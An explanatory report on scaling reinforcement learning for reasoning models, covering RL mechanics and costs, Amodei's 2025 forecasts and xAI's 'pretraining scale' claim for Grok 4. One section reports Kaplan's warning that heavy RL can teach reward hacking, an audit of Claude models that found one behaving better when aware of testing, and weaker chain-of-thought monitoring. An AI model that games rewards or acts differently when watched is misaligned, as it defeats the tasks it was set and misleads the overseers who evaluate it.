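# What Anthropic and xAI leaders have said about scaling reinforcement learning for reasoning models

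## What does it mean to scale RL, and how does that differ from thinking longer?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and Grok, first learn to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus, a stage called pretraining. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, and training makes the kinds of attempts that earn a reward more likely. Since 2024, AI companies have rapidly increased the computation ("compute") they use for RL, largely to produce reasoning models, which write out a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

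In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described RL on reasoning as a new kind of scaling and said that spending on it was still small but about to rise fast. In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said it had trained Grok 4 with RL "at pretraining scale". Both statements are about compute used in training. But a reasoning model also uses a lot of compute each time it answers, and its better scores may come as much from that as from the extra training.

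### How RL trains a model

Pretraining needs only text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each position the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning as a by-product of learning to continue text.

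RL needs tasks and a way to score attempts at them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the process in unusual detail. In each training step, the model R1-Zero wrote 16 complete attempts, or rollouts, at each of 32 questions, 512 in all. A program then checked every rollout by comparing a maths answer with the known solution or running code against a set of tests. It gave further credit for laying out the reasoning and the answer in the required format, but nothing graded the reasoning itself. Researchers call this kind of score a verifiable reward.

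What counts for learning is how a rollout did against the other attempts at the same question:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16

Suppose four of the 16 attempts are right, and each right attempt scores 1 and each wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update makes the tokens in the right attempts more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable, within limits that keep any single step small. If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. RL of this kind therefore works only on tasks the model can already solve some of the time.

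DeepSeek repeated the step 10,400 times. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school math students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The run took about 101,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip), which would cost $202,000 at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) puts the run's compute at 3.75% of that used to pretrain the underlying model.

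To scale RL is to multiply that effort, with more steps, more rollouts or longer ones. Khatri and colleagues spent over 400,000 GPU-hours on finding out what the extra compute buys, and found that the gains follow an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R is the share of attempts that succeed after RL compute C, R₀ is the share at the start, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. The middle of the curve looks like a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of compute, so each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of points there, before the curve flattens. In the largest run, on a model with 8 billion parameters, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the next 50,000. The training recipe mattered as well as the amount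 of compute. Computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

### How much a rollout teaches

In pretraining, a model can learn from every token, while in RL it gets one verdict at the end of each rollout. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, quantified this difference in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay posted by Oxford AIGI. Picking one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes about 16 bits of information, so an untrained model could learn at most that much from seeing the next token. A model well into pretraining can already predict much of the text, and Ord estimates that about 3 bits per token remain to be learned. A right-or-wrong verdict carries at most one bit, and the model may have written more than 10,000 tokens to get it. That is less than 0.0001 bits per token, tens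 of thousands of times less than in pretraining. On long tasks, where a single rollout may run to a million tokens, the difference is a factor of millions.

Each verdict provides at most one bit of information, which happens when the model succeeds half the time. At a 10% success rate, a verdict provides about 0.47 bits on average. At 1%, it provides about 0.08, because the model nearly always fails, as expected.

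*LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI developer Thinking Machines, points out that by this count R1-Zero's entire run of 5.3 million rollouts supplied at most 5.3 million bits. The company also tested whether RL needs so little capacity, using LoRA, a technique that freezes a model's original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. In one experiment on maths problems, RL could supply at most about 320,000 bits. Training the smallest set, with 3 million weights, worked as well as training all 8 billion of the model's own. In ordinary supervised training on large datasets, small sets ran out of capacity and fell behind. These results suggest that RL adds little information to a model, as the bit count implies.

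RL may still be worthwhile despite these figures. Ord concedes that they are upper limits and that a model may learn less in either kind of training. Graded rewards for partial success could also carry more than one bit, and much of what pretraining offers, such as the exact wording of a hasty online comment, is worth very little. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post that its author labels speculative, argues that RL's few bits all concern whether the task succeeded, while most of pretraining's bits concern something else. This would explain why RL can bring strong gains in as few as ten steps, and why it works better than training a model to imitate its own successful rollouts, even though imitation provides a signal at every token. The post still accepts that a few bits can change a model only a little, so RL depends on a strong pretrained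 model.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides some experimental support. It compared a 14-billion-parameter model before and after RL on mathematics, sampling 16 answers to each of 240 questions and sorting them by solution strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Only about 13% of the answers after RL used a strategy missing from the original model's 16 attempts, and a larger sample from the original model might have included some of those strategies too. If RL mostly selects among methods that a model already has, it can work with few bits of information. However, the run lasted only 200 steps, so the results may not apply to RL on the scale that xAI claimed.

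### Thinking longer, and o1's two curves

Inference compute is what a trained model uses when it answers. The model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token it writes, so the total grows with the length of the answer, including the chain of thought. *Claude's extended thinking* (Anthropic, 2025) describes two ways to use more inference compute, neither of which changes the model's weights. The first is to write a longer chain of thought. On maths questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy rose with the logarithm of the number of thinking tokens. The second is to make many separate attempts in parallel, then use a vote or a scoring model to pick the answer. This need not make the user wait longer, but every attempt uses compute. With the equivalent of 256 attempts, a scoring model and a budget of 64,000 thinking tokens, the same model reached 84.8% on GPQA, a set of hard science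 questions.

OpenAI had already shown both kinds of scaling in September 2024, when it announced o1, its first reasoning model. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) plots o1's accuracy on AIME against the compute spent on RL in one chart and the compute spent on answering in another. Accuracy climbs steadily in both, with compute on a logarithmic scale. On the 2024 AIME, o1 solved 74% of problems with one attempt each, 83% with a vote among 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts. GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model, solved 12%.

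Newer models overtook o1 long ago, but people still base arguments on its charts, even though OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, for instance, Ord reads the charts' slopes as evidence that adding compute to RL training improves performance less than using it to let the model think longer.

### Why the two are hard to separate

RL changes how long a model thinks. R1-Zero's responses grew steadily longer during training, although DeepSeek never rewarded length, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. At step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of a rollout to 65,536 tokens, and accuracy and response length both jumped. A later version of R1-Zero had more RL training and also used more compute on each answer, so its higher score cannot be attributed to RL alone. The same problem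 applies to o1's training curve, because OpenAI gave no response lengths for the points on it. A clean test would vary the amount of RL while holding the number of tokens fixed, then vary the number of tokens while holding the amount of RL fixed.

Simply giving a pretrained model a bigger token budget doesn't produce the same result, because RL teaches the model to use the extra tokens. The research group Epoch AI, in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), agrees with Ord that RL makes new tasks possible largely in this way. Longer thinking in turn means that every RL step needs more compute, because rollouts are inference.

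More RL does not always mean longer answers. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes RL with a penalty on thinking time. On tests such as AIME, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve the problems with far fewer tokens, and then lengthened its solutions again as it improved further. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.

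Industry-wide data don't separate the effects of scaling RL from those of thinking longer either. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports faster progress on three of four measures from about the time reasoning models appeared, but heavier RL, more inference compute and reasoning tokens all arrived within the same few months.

### What each kind of scaling costs

A developer pays for training once per model and for inference on every use. If training costs T and each answer costs c, the average cost over n answers is T/n + c. Serving more answers lowers T/n but not c. Ord estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning gains came with chains of thought about 30 times longer, which multiplies c by about 30 for every answer at that level of performance.

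Epoch AI accepts the distinction but doubts the burden will last, because the cost of reaching a given level of capability has been falling very roughly five- to tenfold a year. Scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and 5 million that December. The newer model cost more per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold.

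Scaling RL at first seemed to add almost nothing to the cost of training, because RL started from such a low base. If pretraining costs 1 and RL costs r, ten times more RL raises the total from 1 + r to 1 + 10r.

| RL as a share of pretraining | Total cost before | Total after ten times more RL | Total multiplies by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.10 | 1.09 |
| 3.75% (R1-Zero) | 1.04 | 1.38 | 1.33 |
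| 10% | 1.10 | 2.00 | 1.8 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 11.00 | 5.5 |

A company whose RL compute starts at 1% of its pretraining compute can increase RL a hundredfold and not quite double its total training cost. The next tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5, and each one after that multiplies it by nearly ten. Companies have moved quickly through the early range, where large increases in RL raise the total much less. Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase in RL compute from o1 to its successor o3, and a similar leap from Grok 3 to Grok 4. Amodei's "crossover point" of January 2025 belongs near the top of the table, and Grok 4 belongs in the bottom row if "pretraining scale" means that RL used as much compute as pretraining.

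The table assumes that a unit of compute costs the same in both stages, which is not quite true. A model has to write its rollouts one token at a time, which leaves chips idle while data loads from memory, as *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* explains. RL therefore tends to get fewer arithmetic operations (FLOP, the usual unit for training compute) out of each GPU-hour than pretraining does. A company could spend as much money on RL as on pretraining and still use far fewer FLOP for RL.

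## What have Amodei and his colleagues at Anthropic said, and did spending follow?

Amodei first set out his view of RL at length in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay responding to DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025. R1 was a reasoning model with results close to those of OpenAI's o1, and Nvidia's share price fell by about 17% after its release. Weeks earlier, Amodei had called for tighter American controls on chip exports to China. R1 seemed to undercut his case, because a Chinese company had nearly caught up on a small budget. Amodei replied that R1 was cheap to make because this kind of RL was new, and that reasoning models would soon become more expensive.

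### The January 2025 essay

Amodei based the argument on three "dynamics". One, which he called scaling laws, is that results improve smoothly as training compute increases. In his made-up example, a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40%, and a $100 million model solves 60%.

Amodei uses "shifting the curve" to describe improvements in methods and hardware that make a given result cheaper. If a new technique doubles efficiency, a model that would have cost $10 million to train costs $5 million instead. He guessed that such improvements were cutting costs about fourfold a year, well above the 1.68-fold his team had estimated in 2020. He added that companies spend the savings on smarter models, so training budgets keep rising even as any fixed level of ability gets cheaper.

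Amodei uses "shifting the paradigm" to describe companies finding something new to scale. From 2020 to 2023 they mainly scaled pretraining. In 2024 they began to scale RL that trains models to write chains of thought. Amodei wrote that every company was still spending little on this RL, and that at that stage "spending $1M instead of $0.1M is enough to get huge gains." He said companies were working quickly to raise the amount to "hundreds of millions and billions". This put the industry at a temporary "crossover point", where any company with a strong pretrained model could add RL cheaply and get a good reasoning model. He wrote that this would "rapidly cease to be true" as everyone scaled up RL.

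Amodei claimed large gains only for "certain select, objectively measurable tasks", such as maths and coding competitions, and for reasoning that resembles them. He did not say when he expected spending to reach the billions or whether he meant spending per model or per company, and he disclosed nothing about Anthropic's own RL budget.

### What the claim does in the case for export controls

Amodei had to explain why two models were so cheap. He attributed the low cost of V3, the pretrained model under R1, to a general fall in training costs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train, and DeepSeek reported about $6 million for V3. Amodei estimated that costs were falling fourfold a year and that V3 was about a factor of two behind on the scaling curve. A model about eight times cheaper than its American predecessors would therefore have been on trend, and by his figures V3 was no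 cheaper than that.

Amodei explained R1 by the crossover point, because it had arrived only months after o1, too soon for the falling curve to account for it. If RL spending was about to rise from almost nothing in early 2025 to hundreds of millions of dollars, R1 showed little about who could keep up later, which would depend on access to chips. He expected that building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. In February 2025 he told Jordan Schneider, of the newsletter ChinaTalk, that one Chinese company had joined the three to five American ones near the frontier, and that its chip supply would determine whether it stayed there.

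Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues instead that scarcity was pushing Chinese engineers to use chips more efficiently, so the controls might be speeding up China's progress while costing American companies sales. Amodei denied that the controls had caused DeepSeek's innovations. He cited reports that the company had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, which he guessed was within a factor of two or three of the number the major American companies had.

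Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, so it stood to gain from controls that held back a rival and from the view that R1's low cost was a temporary accident. Amodei's geopolitical argument does not depend on that interest, and he said he did not regard DeepSeek's researchers as adversaries. But the essay's policy conclusion relies on his account of RL spending, which nobody outside the companies could check at the time.

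### From maths contests to "a wide variety" of tasks

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, made a similar argument in a June 2025 talk at Y Combinator's AI Startup School, presenting pretraining and RL as two stages that both improve predictably with compute. For RL, he pointed to an older study by Andy Jones, who had trained programs to play the board game Hex and found regular gains from more compute. Hex has fixed rules and a clear winner, so it is a much easier case for RL than most of the work people want from a language model.

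Amodei made a broader claim in February 2026, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026). Patel pointed out that researchers had published trends for pretraining over many orders of magnitude of compute, but that for RL there was "no publicly known scaling law". Amodei answered that he had held the same hypothesis since 2017, when he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". The hypothesis is that clever techniques matter little compared with a few basics, chiefly compute, plenty of broad data, long training and an objective that keeps working at scale. RL supplies such an objective, as does predicting text.

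As evidence, he mentioned other companies' results on maths contests, where scores rose with the logarithm of training compute. He said Anthropic saw the same pattern on "a wide variety of RL tasks". That range is much broader than the measurable tasks in the 2025 essay, but he didn't name any of the new tasks or give any numbers.

Patel's objection was slightly out of date, since Khatri and colleagues had published their S-shaped curve the previous October. The objection still held for models of Claude's size, which are far larger than the ones in that study. The S-shape also means that Amodei's observation can't show how close the ceiling is, because a company in the middle of the curve can see steady gains for a long time.

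Amodei expected RL to repeat the history of pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-1 learned from a narrow body of mostly literary text and did poorly on other kinds. GPT-2 learned from a wide range of web text and began to generalise. RL had likewise started with maths contests, moved on to code and was now spreading to many other tasks. Patel asked why companies were building practice environments to teach models Excel or Slack one at a time if models would soon learn on the job. Amodei said that Anthropic wanted variety so that its models would generalise, and was not trying to cover every skill.

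Patel also suspected that the emphasis on verifiable tasks showed a lack of faith in generalisation. Amodei said that Anthropic already saw "substantial generalization from things that verify to things that don't". His one remaining doubt, a small one compared with the restriction from 2025, was about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like CRISPR or writing a novel.

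### Kaplan's warning about heavy RL

By December 2026 Anthropic was also discussing RL as a danger. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss (a measure of how badly a pretrained model predicts text) and other measurements. A company would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea but objected that pretraining loss does not reflect RL.

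Kaplan expected companies to respond to a limit on pretraining alone by applying very heavy RL to smaller, cheaper pretrained models, according to a Chinese news account, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). They might even move ordinary next-token prediction into the RL stage, where the limit would not apply. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that Anthropic also worries that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

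Kaplan thought this route riskier because RL rewards whatever the scoring measures. Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, and one badly designed reward can teach a model to maximize its score at the expense of the task. More intense training strengthens this habit. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan linked some recent alignment incidents to faulty environments.

He also presented data from an automated audit of four Claude models that went through post-training (the training after pretraining, including RL) at around the same time. Lower scores in the audit mean less misaligned behaviour.

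| Model, from smallest to largest | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The larger models did better, which fits Kaplan's view that a stronger pretrained model generalises more readily from alignment training. He called the evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it might be in a test, which may have improved its behaviour. A larger problem is that the comparison varies the strength of the pretrained model, while the warning concerns the amount of RL. Four models from one round of post-training can't show what happens when a company does several times as much RL on the same pretrained model.

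OpenAI worries about the opposite tradeoff, in which a stronger pretrained model can do more without writing out its reasoning and so leaves monitors less to read. Kaplan accepted this and said that a recent Claude model had become better at controlling its chain of thought on request. He judged that monitoring models would improve along with pretraining, and that unrestricted RL was the greater risk. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, because a limit on loss would constrain its own next models.

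### What the companies spent

DeepSeek's figures support Amodei's account of how cheap RL was in early 2025, including his statement that producing R1 from V3 "was probably very cheap". In the version of its R1 paper published in *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek reported a cost of $294,000, including $202,000 for the run that made R1-Zero. The total is about 5% of the $6 million for V3, and it excludes staff, failed attempts and earlier experiments. The R1-Zero run produced a leap on the AIME maths contest, and its cost was within the $0.1 million to $1 million range in Amodei's example, so his claim of huge gains at that price was accurate, at least for maths.

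RL's share had grown by December 2025, when DeepSeek reported that the post-training compute budget for its V3.2 model was more than 10% of the cost of pretraining. If pretraining cost about as much as it had for V3, post-training cost more than $600,000. DeepSeek's spending was moving in the direction Amodei had forecast, but it was probably closer to $1 million than $100 million.

The news site The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion over the following year on RL environments, the simulated software, tasks and scoring programs with which a model practises. This was only a plan under discussion, and the compute for training would be an additional expense. The report is still the clearest sign that someone at Anthropic was thinking on the scale described in the essay.

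Anthropic's December 2026 disclosure suggests that it spent smaller sums on individual models. Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, said that most of the Claude models released that year had each used less than 1e26 FLOP of training compute, and many had used considerably less. Some of these models had advanced the frontier. McCandlish clarified that the figure covers RL as well as pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

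To turn that into money, suppose that a chip performs 4e14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour:

1e26 FLOP / 4e14 FLOP per second = 2.5e11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours

69 million chip-hours × $2 = about $140 million

On these assumptions, the two stages of final training together cost less than $140 million for most 2026 Claude models. If RL took half the operations, it cost under $70 million. That would be far more than the $1 million in the essay's example, but it would not reach "hundreds of millions", let alone billions.

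The conversion from FLOP to dollars is less certain for RL, which uses chips less efficiently than pretraining does. If RL ran at only a quarter of the assumed speed, half of 1e26 FLOP would cost about $280 million, and a model could reach the bottom of Amodei's range without crossing the 1e26 line. Anthropic's statement doesn't include the split between pretraining and RL, so we can't tell from it which case is closer to the truth.

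"Most" also allows for exceptions among the biggest models. In a reply to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov noted that Fable and Mythos, Anthropic's largest, could both be above 1e26 FLOP. He assumed 3e26 FLOP for Fable 5, which comes to about $420 million at the same prices. For a larger model whose pretraining Anthropic had postponed until January 2027, he guessed 1.5e27 FLOP, or about $2.1 billion. Both figures are for pretraining, and Nesov acknowledged that he had recently overestimated the smaller Opus models.

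The total for any one model also leaves out most of what a company does with its chips. Amodei made this point about DeepSeek in 2025, when he distinguished the $6 million spent on V3 from the company's chip fleet, worth about $1 billion. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan made the same point about Anthropic. He said that algorithmic progress had dominated recent gains, and that a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 1e26 FLOP in a single run. But he said compute was still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and RL all use it. Companies may well have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on RL across all their projects, but the disclosure makes it much less likely that Anthropic spent that much on RL in the final training of a typical Claude model.

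Anthropic's results are weak evidence of when its RL effort grew. In a late 2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's progress on a broad capability index roughly doubled in speed around the arrival of o1 in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. If Anthropic adopted large-scale RL a year after OpenAI, that would explain the delay and be consistent with heavy investment during 2025. But AI coding agents may instead have begun to speed up Anthropic's research, and the timing alone isn't enough to determine which explanation is right.

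### Did the crossover end?

The low figure for training compute weakens one step in the argument for export controls. The 50,000 chips that Amodei attributed to DeepSeek could perform 1e26 FLOP in about two months at the assumed speed, or somewhat longer because some were H20s, which are less efficient for training. A company with DeepSeek's reported resources therefore had enough compute for the final training run of most 2026 Claude models. If a shortage of chips keeps such a company behind, it does so mainly by limiting how many experiments the company can run to find better methods.

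Amodei's forecast implied that fewer companies would be able to make good reasoning models as RL became expensive, but he proposed no way to measure this. How far open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind closed ones is a reasonable proxy, because DeepSeek and several other companies close behind the leaders release their weights. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each open-weight model's score on a combined index and counted the days since a publicly available closed model had first matched that score.

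Nearly two years after the essay, the best open-weight model was closer to the frontier than R1 had been. R1 was 130 days behind when it came out. Kimi K3, a later Chinese model, was 95 days behind, and its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind at its release in November 2026. By 3 December, K3.1 Pro's lag had grown to 93 days because no open model had overtaken it.

Other measures give a somewhat longer lag. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI's average of about four months, and gets 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks that models can complete. Open models were gaining in those data, with task length doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) see a bigger change in usefulness. They write that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, whereas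 Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, another Chinese model, can handle many of the coding tasks that drove Anthropic's revenue.

On this evidence, the crossover point did not end as Amodei said it would. That doesn't prove RL stayed cheap, because followers can get some of the benefit of another company's RL without paying for it by using distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Amodei took no position on reports that DeepSeek had done this. Published methods and falling costs also help followers, as one would expect from his own idea of "shifting the curve".

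The public gap may also understate the leaders' advantage. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and Anthropic was using a stronger model internally by November 2026. A 90-day lag also means a larger difference in capability when models are improving quickly. The gap doesn't closely follow access to chips, either. Amazon has plenty of chips, but its open-weight model Ergo was 175 days behind when it was released on 1 December 2026, well over twice the lag of Kimi K3.1 Pro at its release.

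## What did xAI claim for Grok 4, and what can "pretraining scale" mean?

Less than six months after Amodei forecast that RL budgets would rise sharply, xAI announced that its RL had reached the scale of pretraining. It introduced Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 with a blog post and a livestream by Musk and several xAI researchers. The post and the livestream both included claims of a tenfold increase in compute, but the claims did not all compare the same things.

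### The launch post and the livestream

According to xAI's launch post, *Grok 4* (2025), the company scaled up pretraining for Grok 3, then used RL to make a reasoning version of it. The trends it saw suggested that it could scale RL much further. For Grok 4, xAI ran RL "at pretraining scale" on Colossus, its cluster of 200,000 GPUs.

xAI credited new infrastructure and algorithms, which it said had made its training six times more compute-efficient. It had also extended its verifiable training data from mainly maths and coding to "many more domains". Performance rose smoothly, the company wrote, over a run with more than ten times the compute that "had been used previously".

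On the livestream, xAI researcher Tony Wu explained that the extra data mattered because RL needs problems that are hard for the model and have a reliable way to tell right answers from wrong ones. Such problems become scarcer as the model improves.

Musk said in the livestream, recorded in Elon Musk Thinking's *Elon Musk’s Gives AI Updates!!!* (2025), that xAI had increased training tenfold from Grok 2 to Grok 3 and tenfold again from Grok 3 to Grok 4, a hundredfold increase overall. Jimmy Ba, an xAI co-founder, said the company had put ten times more compute into RL than any other model had received.

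### Ten times what?

Press reports of the launch describe the tenfold increase in three ways. The Information reported that Grok 4 had ten times the RL compute of Grok 3. *xAI releases Grok 4, claiming Ph.D.-level smarts across all fields* (Buntz, 2025) makes the comparison with rival models, as Ba did. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, applies the increase to all training, as Musk did.

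The comparison with Grok 3's RL is the most credible, because xAI had its own records for both models and the launch post discusses Grok 3's RL just before it gives the figure. For Ba's version, xAI would have needed to know how much RL other companies had done, which those companies don't publish. Ba's version could still be true if Grok 3 had already received about as much RL as the leading rival.

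Musk's version is hard to reconcile with the others. Wu said the extra compute went into pretraining between Grok 2 and Grok 3, and into reasoning and RL between Grok 3 and Grok 4. The livestream's opening slide also appeared to show equal pretraining for Grok 3 and Grok 4, with RL on Grok 4 as large as its pretraining. If pretraining was 1 unit for both models and RL rose tenfold, from 0.1 to 1, total training compute rose only from 1.1 to 2, or about 1.8-fold.

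The total would have risen tenfold, to 11 units, only if RL had reached 10 units, or ten times pretraining, and xAI never claimed that. If Musk was right about the step from Grok 2 to Grok 3, Grok 4 had about 18 times as much training as Grok 2.

Outside estimates of the increase are also far below 100-fold. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 2 took 3.0e25 FLOP to train and Grok 4 about 5e26, which is 17 times as much. A hundredfold increase would be 3e27. The close match with 18 is partly luck, because Epoch AI attributes nearly all of the increase to Grok 3, which it puts at 4.6e26 FLOP. Musk may have multiplied a tenfold increase in pretraining by a tenfold increase in RL, which gives 100 but doesn't measure any total.

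### Equal FLOP, equal GPU-hours or the same cluster

Even with Grok 3 as the baseline, "pretraining scale" could mean that RL used as many arithmetic operations as pretraining, that it used as many chips for as long, or only that it ran on the same large cluster. The first two would be nearly equivalent if chips performed operations at the same rate in both stages, but they perform fewer per hour when generating rollouts.

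To estimate the training costs of two Chinese companies, Denain and Wu (2026) assumed in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that chips reach 15–35% of their peak speed in pretraining and 5–20% in RL. Their appendix uses a lower range for RL, 1–10%. At the midpoints of these ranges, a chip performs between about a fifth and a half as many operations in an hour of RL as in an hour of pretraining. These are assumptions about other companies' chips, and xAI may have done better or worse.

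Suppose that RL performs a quarter as many operations per GPU-hour as pretraining, and that Grok 3 had a tenth as much RL as Grok 4. The table shows the number of operations, with pretraining again set to 1 unit.

| What xAI matched to pretraining | RL for Grok 4 | Total for Grok 4 | Increase over Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP | 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| GPU-hours | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.2 times |
| Only the cluster | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

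If xAI matched only the cluster used for pretraining, "pretraining scale" implies no minimum amount of reinforcement learning compute, because a company can use 200,000 GPUs for a week or for four months.

The sixfold efficiency gain makes it harder to work out how much raw compute xAI used for RL. xAI credited the gain to better infrastructure, which can get more operations out of each GPU-hour, and better algorithms, which can get more learning out of each operation, but didn't say how much each contributed. If "more than ten times" refers to the compute the old methods would have needed to get the same result, raw RL compute may have risen only about 1.7-fold, since 1.7 times 6 is about 10. If it refers to raw compute, the old methods would have needed about 60 times the earlier run's compute to match the new run. The second reading is more natural because xAI wrote of "training on" more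 compute, but the post doesn't rule out the first.

The timeline gives some reason to read "pretraining scale" as equal GPU-hours rather than equal FLOP. Suppose that pretraining used 100,000 H100 chips for three months, or about 220 million GPU-hours. At 40% of peak speed, that would be about 3e26 FLOP. All 200,000 GPUs in Colossus could have supplied the same number of GPU-hours for RL in about 45 days. If RL ran at a quarter of pretraining's speed, matching the FLOP would have taken them about 180 days, but Ba said on the livestream that Grok 3 was only four months old. Equal FLOP remains possible, because xAI could have started RL before it released Grok 3 or used its efficiency gain to keep the chips busier, but it would have taken most of the cluster for most of the available time.

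On these assumptions, Grok 4's total training compute comes to about 6e26 FLOP if reinforcement learning and pretraining used the same number of operations, and about 4e26 if they used the same number of GPU-hours. Epoch AI's figure of 5e26 is between the two, so it doesn't show which interpretation is right.

In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, and cost $490 million. If half of that money went to RL, xAI spent about $245 million on it, already within the "hundreds of millions" Amodei had forecast. But Epoch AI didn't measure RL separately. It started from Grok 3's training and assumed how much xAI had scaled it up, and it warns that xAI's public statements "are often vague".

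### The scores

xAI's main exhibit was Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 questions released in January 2025. Scientific American describes it as the work of nearly 1,000 experts in more than 100 disciplines, with questions on subjects from classics to quantum chemistry. The launch post charts Grok 4's accuracy on the text-only questions against an axis labelled simply "Compute".

The chart combines three ways of improving the score. Wu said that accuracy without tools rose from single digits to about a quarter as RL compute increased. Training the model to use tools, such as a code interpreter and web search, raised it to about 40%. Grok 3 could also use tools, but it had no specific training in them, and Wu said it was much less reliable. The last gain, to 50.7%, came from parallel test-time compute. Grok 4 Heavy, a version that xAI sold for $300 a month, runs several agents on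 the same question and lets them compare their work. Musk said that this used roughly ten times as much compute per answer.

That final figure is for the text-only questions. Wu acknowledged that scores dipped on the full exam, which includes images, and Musk called the model "partially blind".

*Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* gives xAI's figures for single-agent models:

| Model | Without tools | With tools |
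|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 25.4% | 38.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 21.6% | 26.9% |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 21.0% | 24.9% |

Grok 4's lead over Gemini was about 12 points with tools but only 4 without them. If Ba was right that Grok 4 had ten times the RL of any rival, a 4-point lead is modest for that much more RL. The models also had different pretraining, so the table doesn't show how much RL contributed.

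Grok 4 also set a record of 15.9% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, where Claude Opus 4 had scored 8.6%. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, confirmed the result on private questions before the launch. The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI* gives ARC Prize's later results for the two models, about 16% for Grok 4 at $2 to $4 a task and 9.9% for GPT-5 at $0.73. By the end of 2025, ARC Prize had verified a score of 37.6% for Anthropic's Opus 4.5, at $2.20 a task.

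### Did the gains carry over to practical work?

Independent tests broadly confirmed that Grok 4 was strong, though less so in coding. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked it ahead of the leading models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek on GPQA Diamond, the 2024 AIME and LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. It ranked behind OpenAI's small model o4-mini on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, and fourth on HumanEval, an older coding test.

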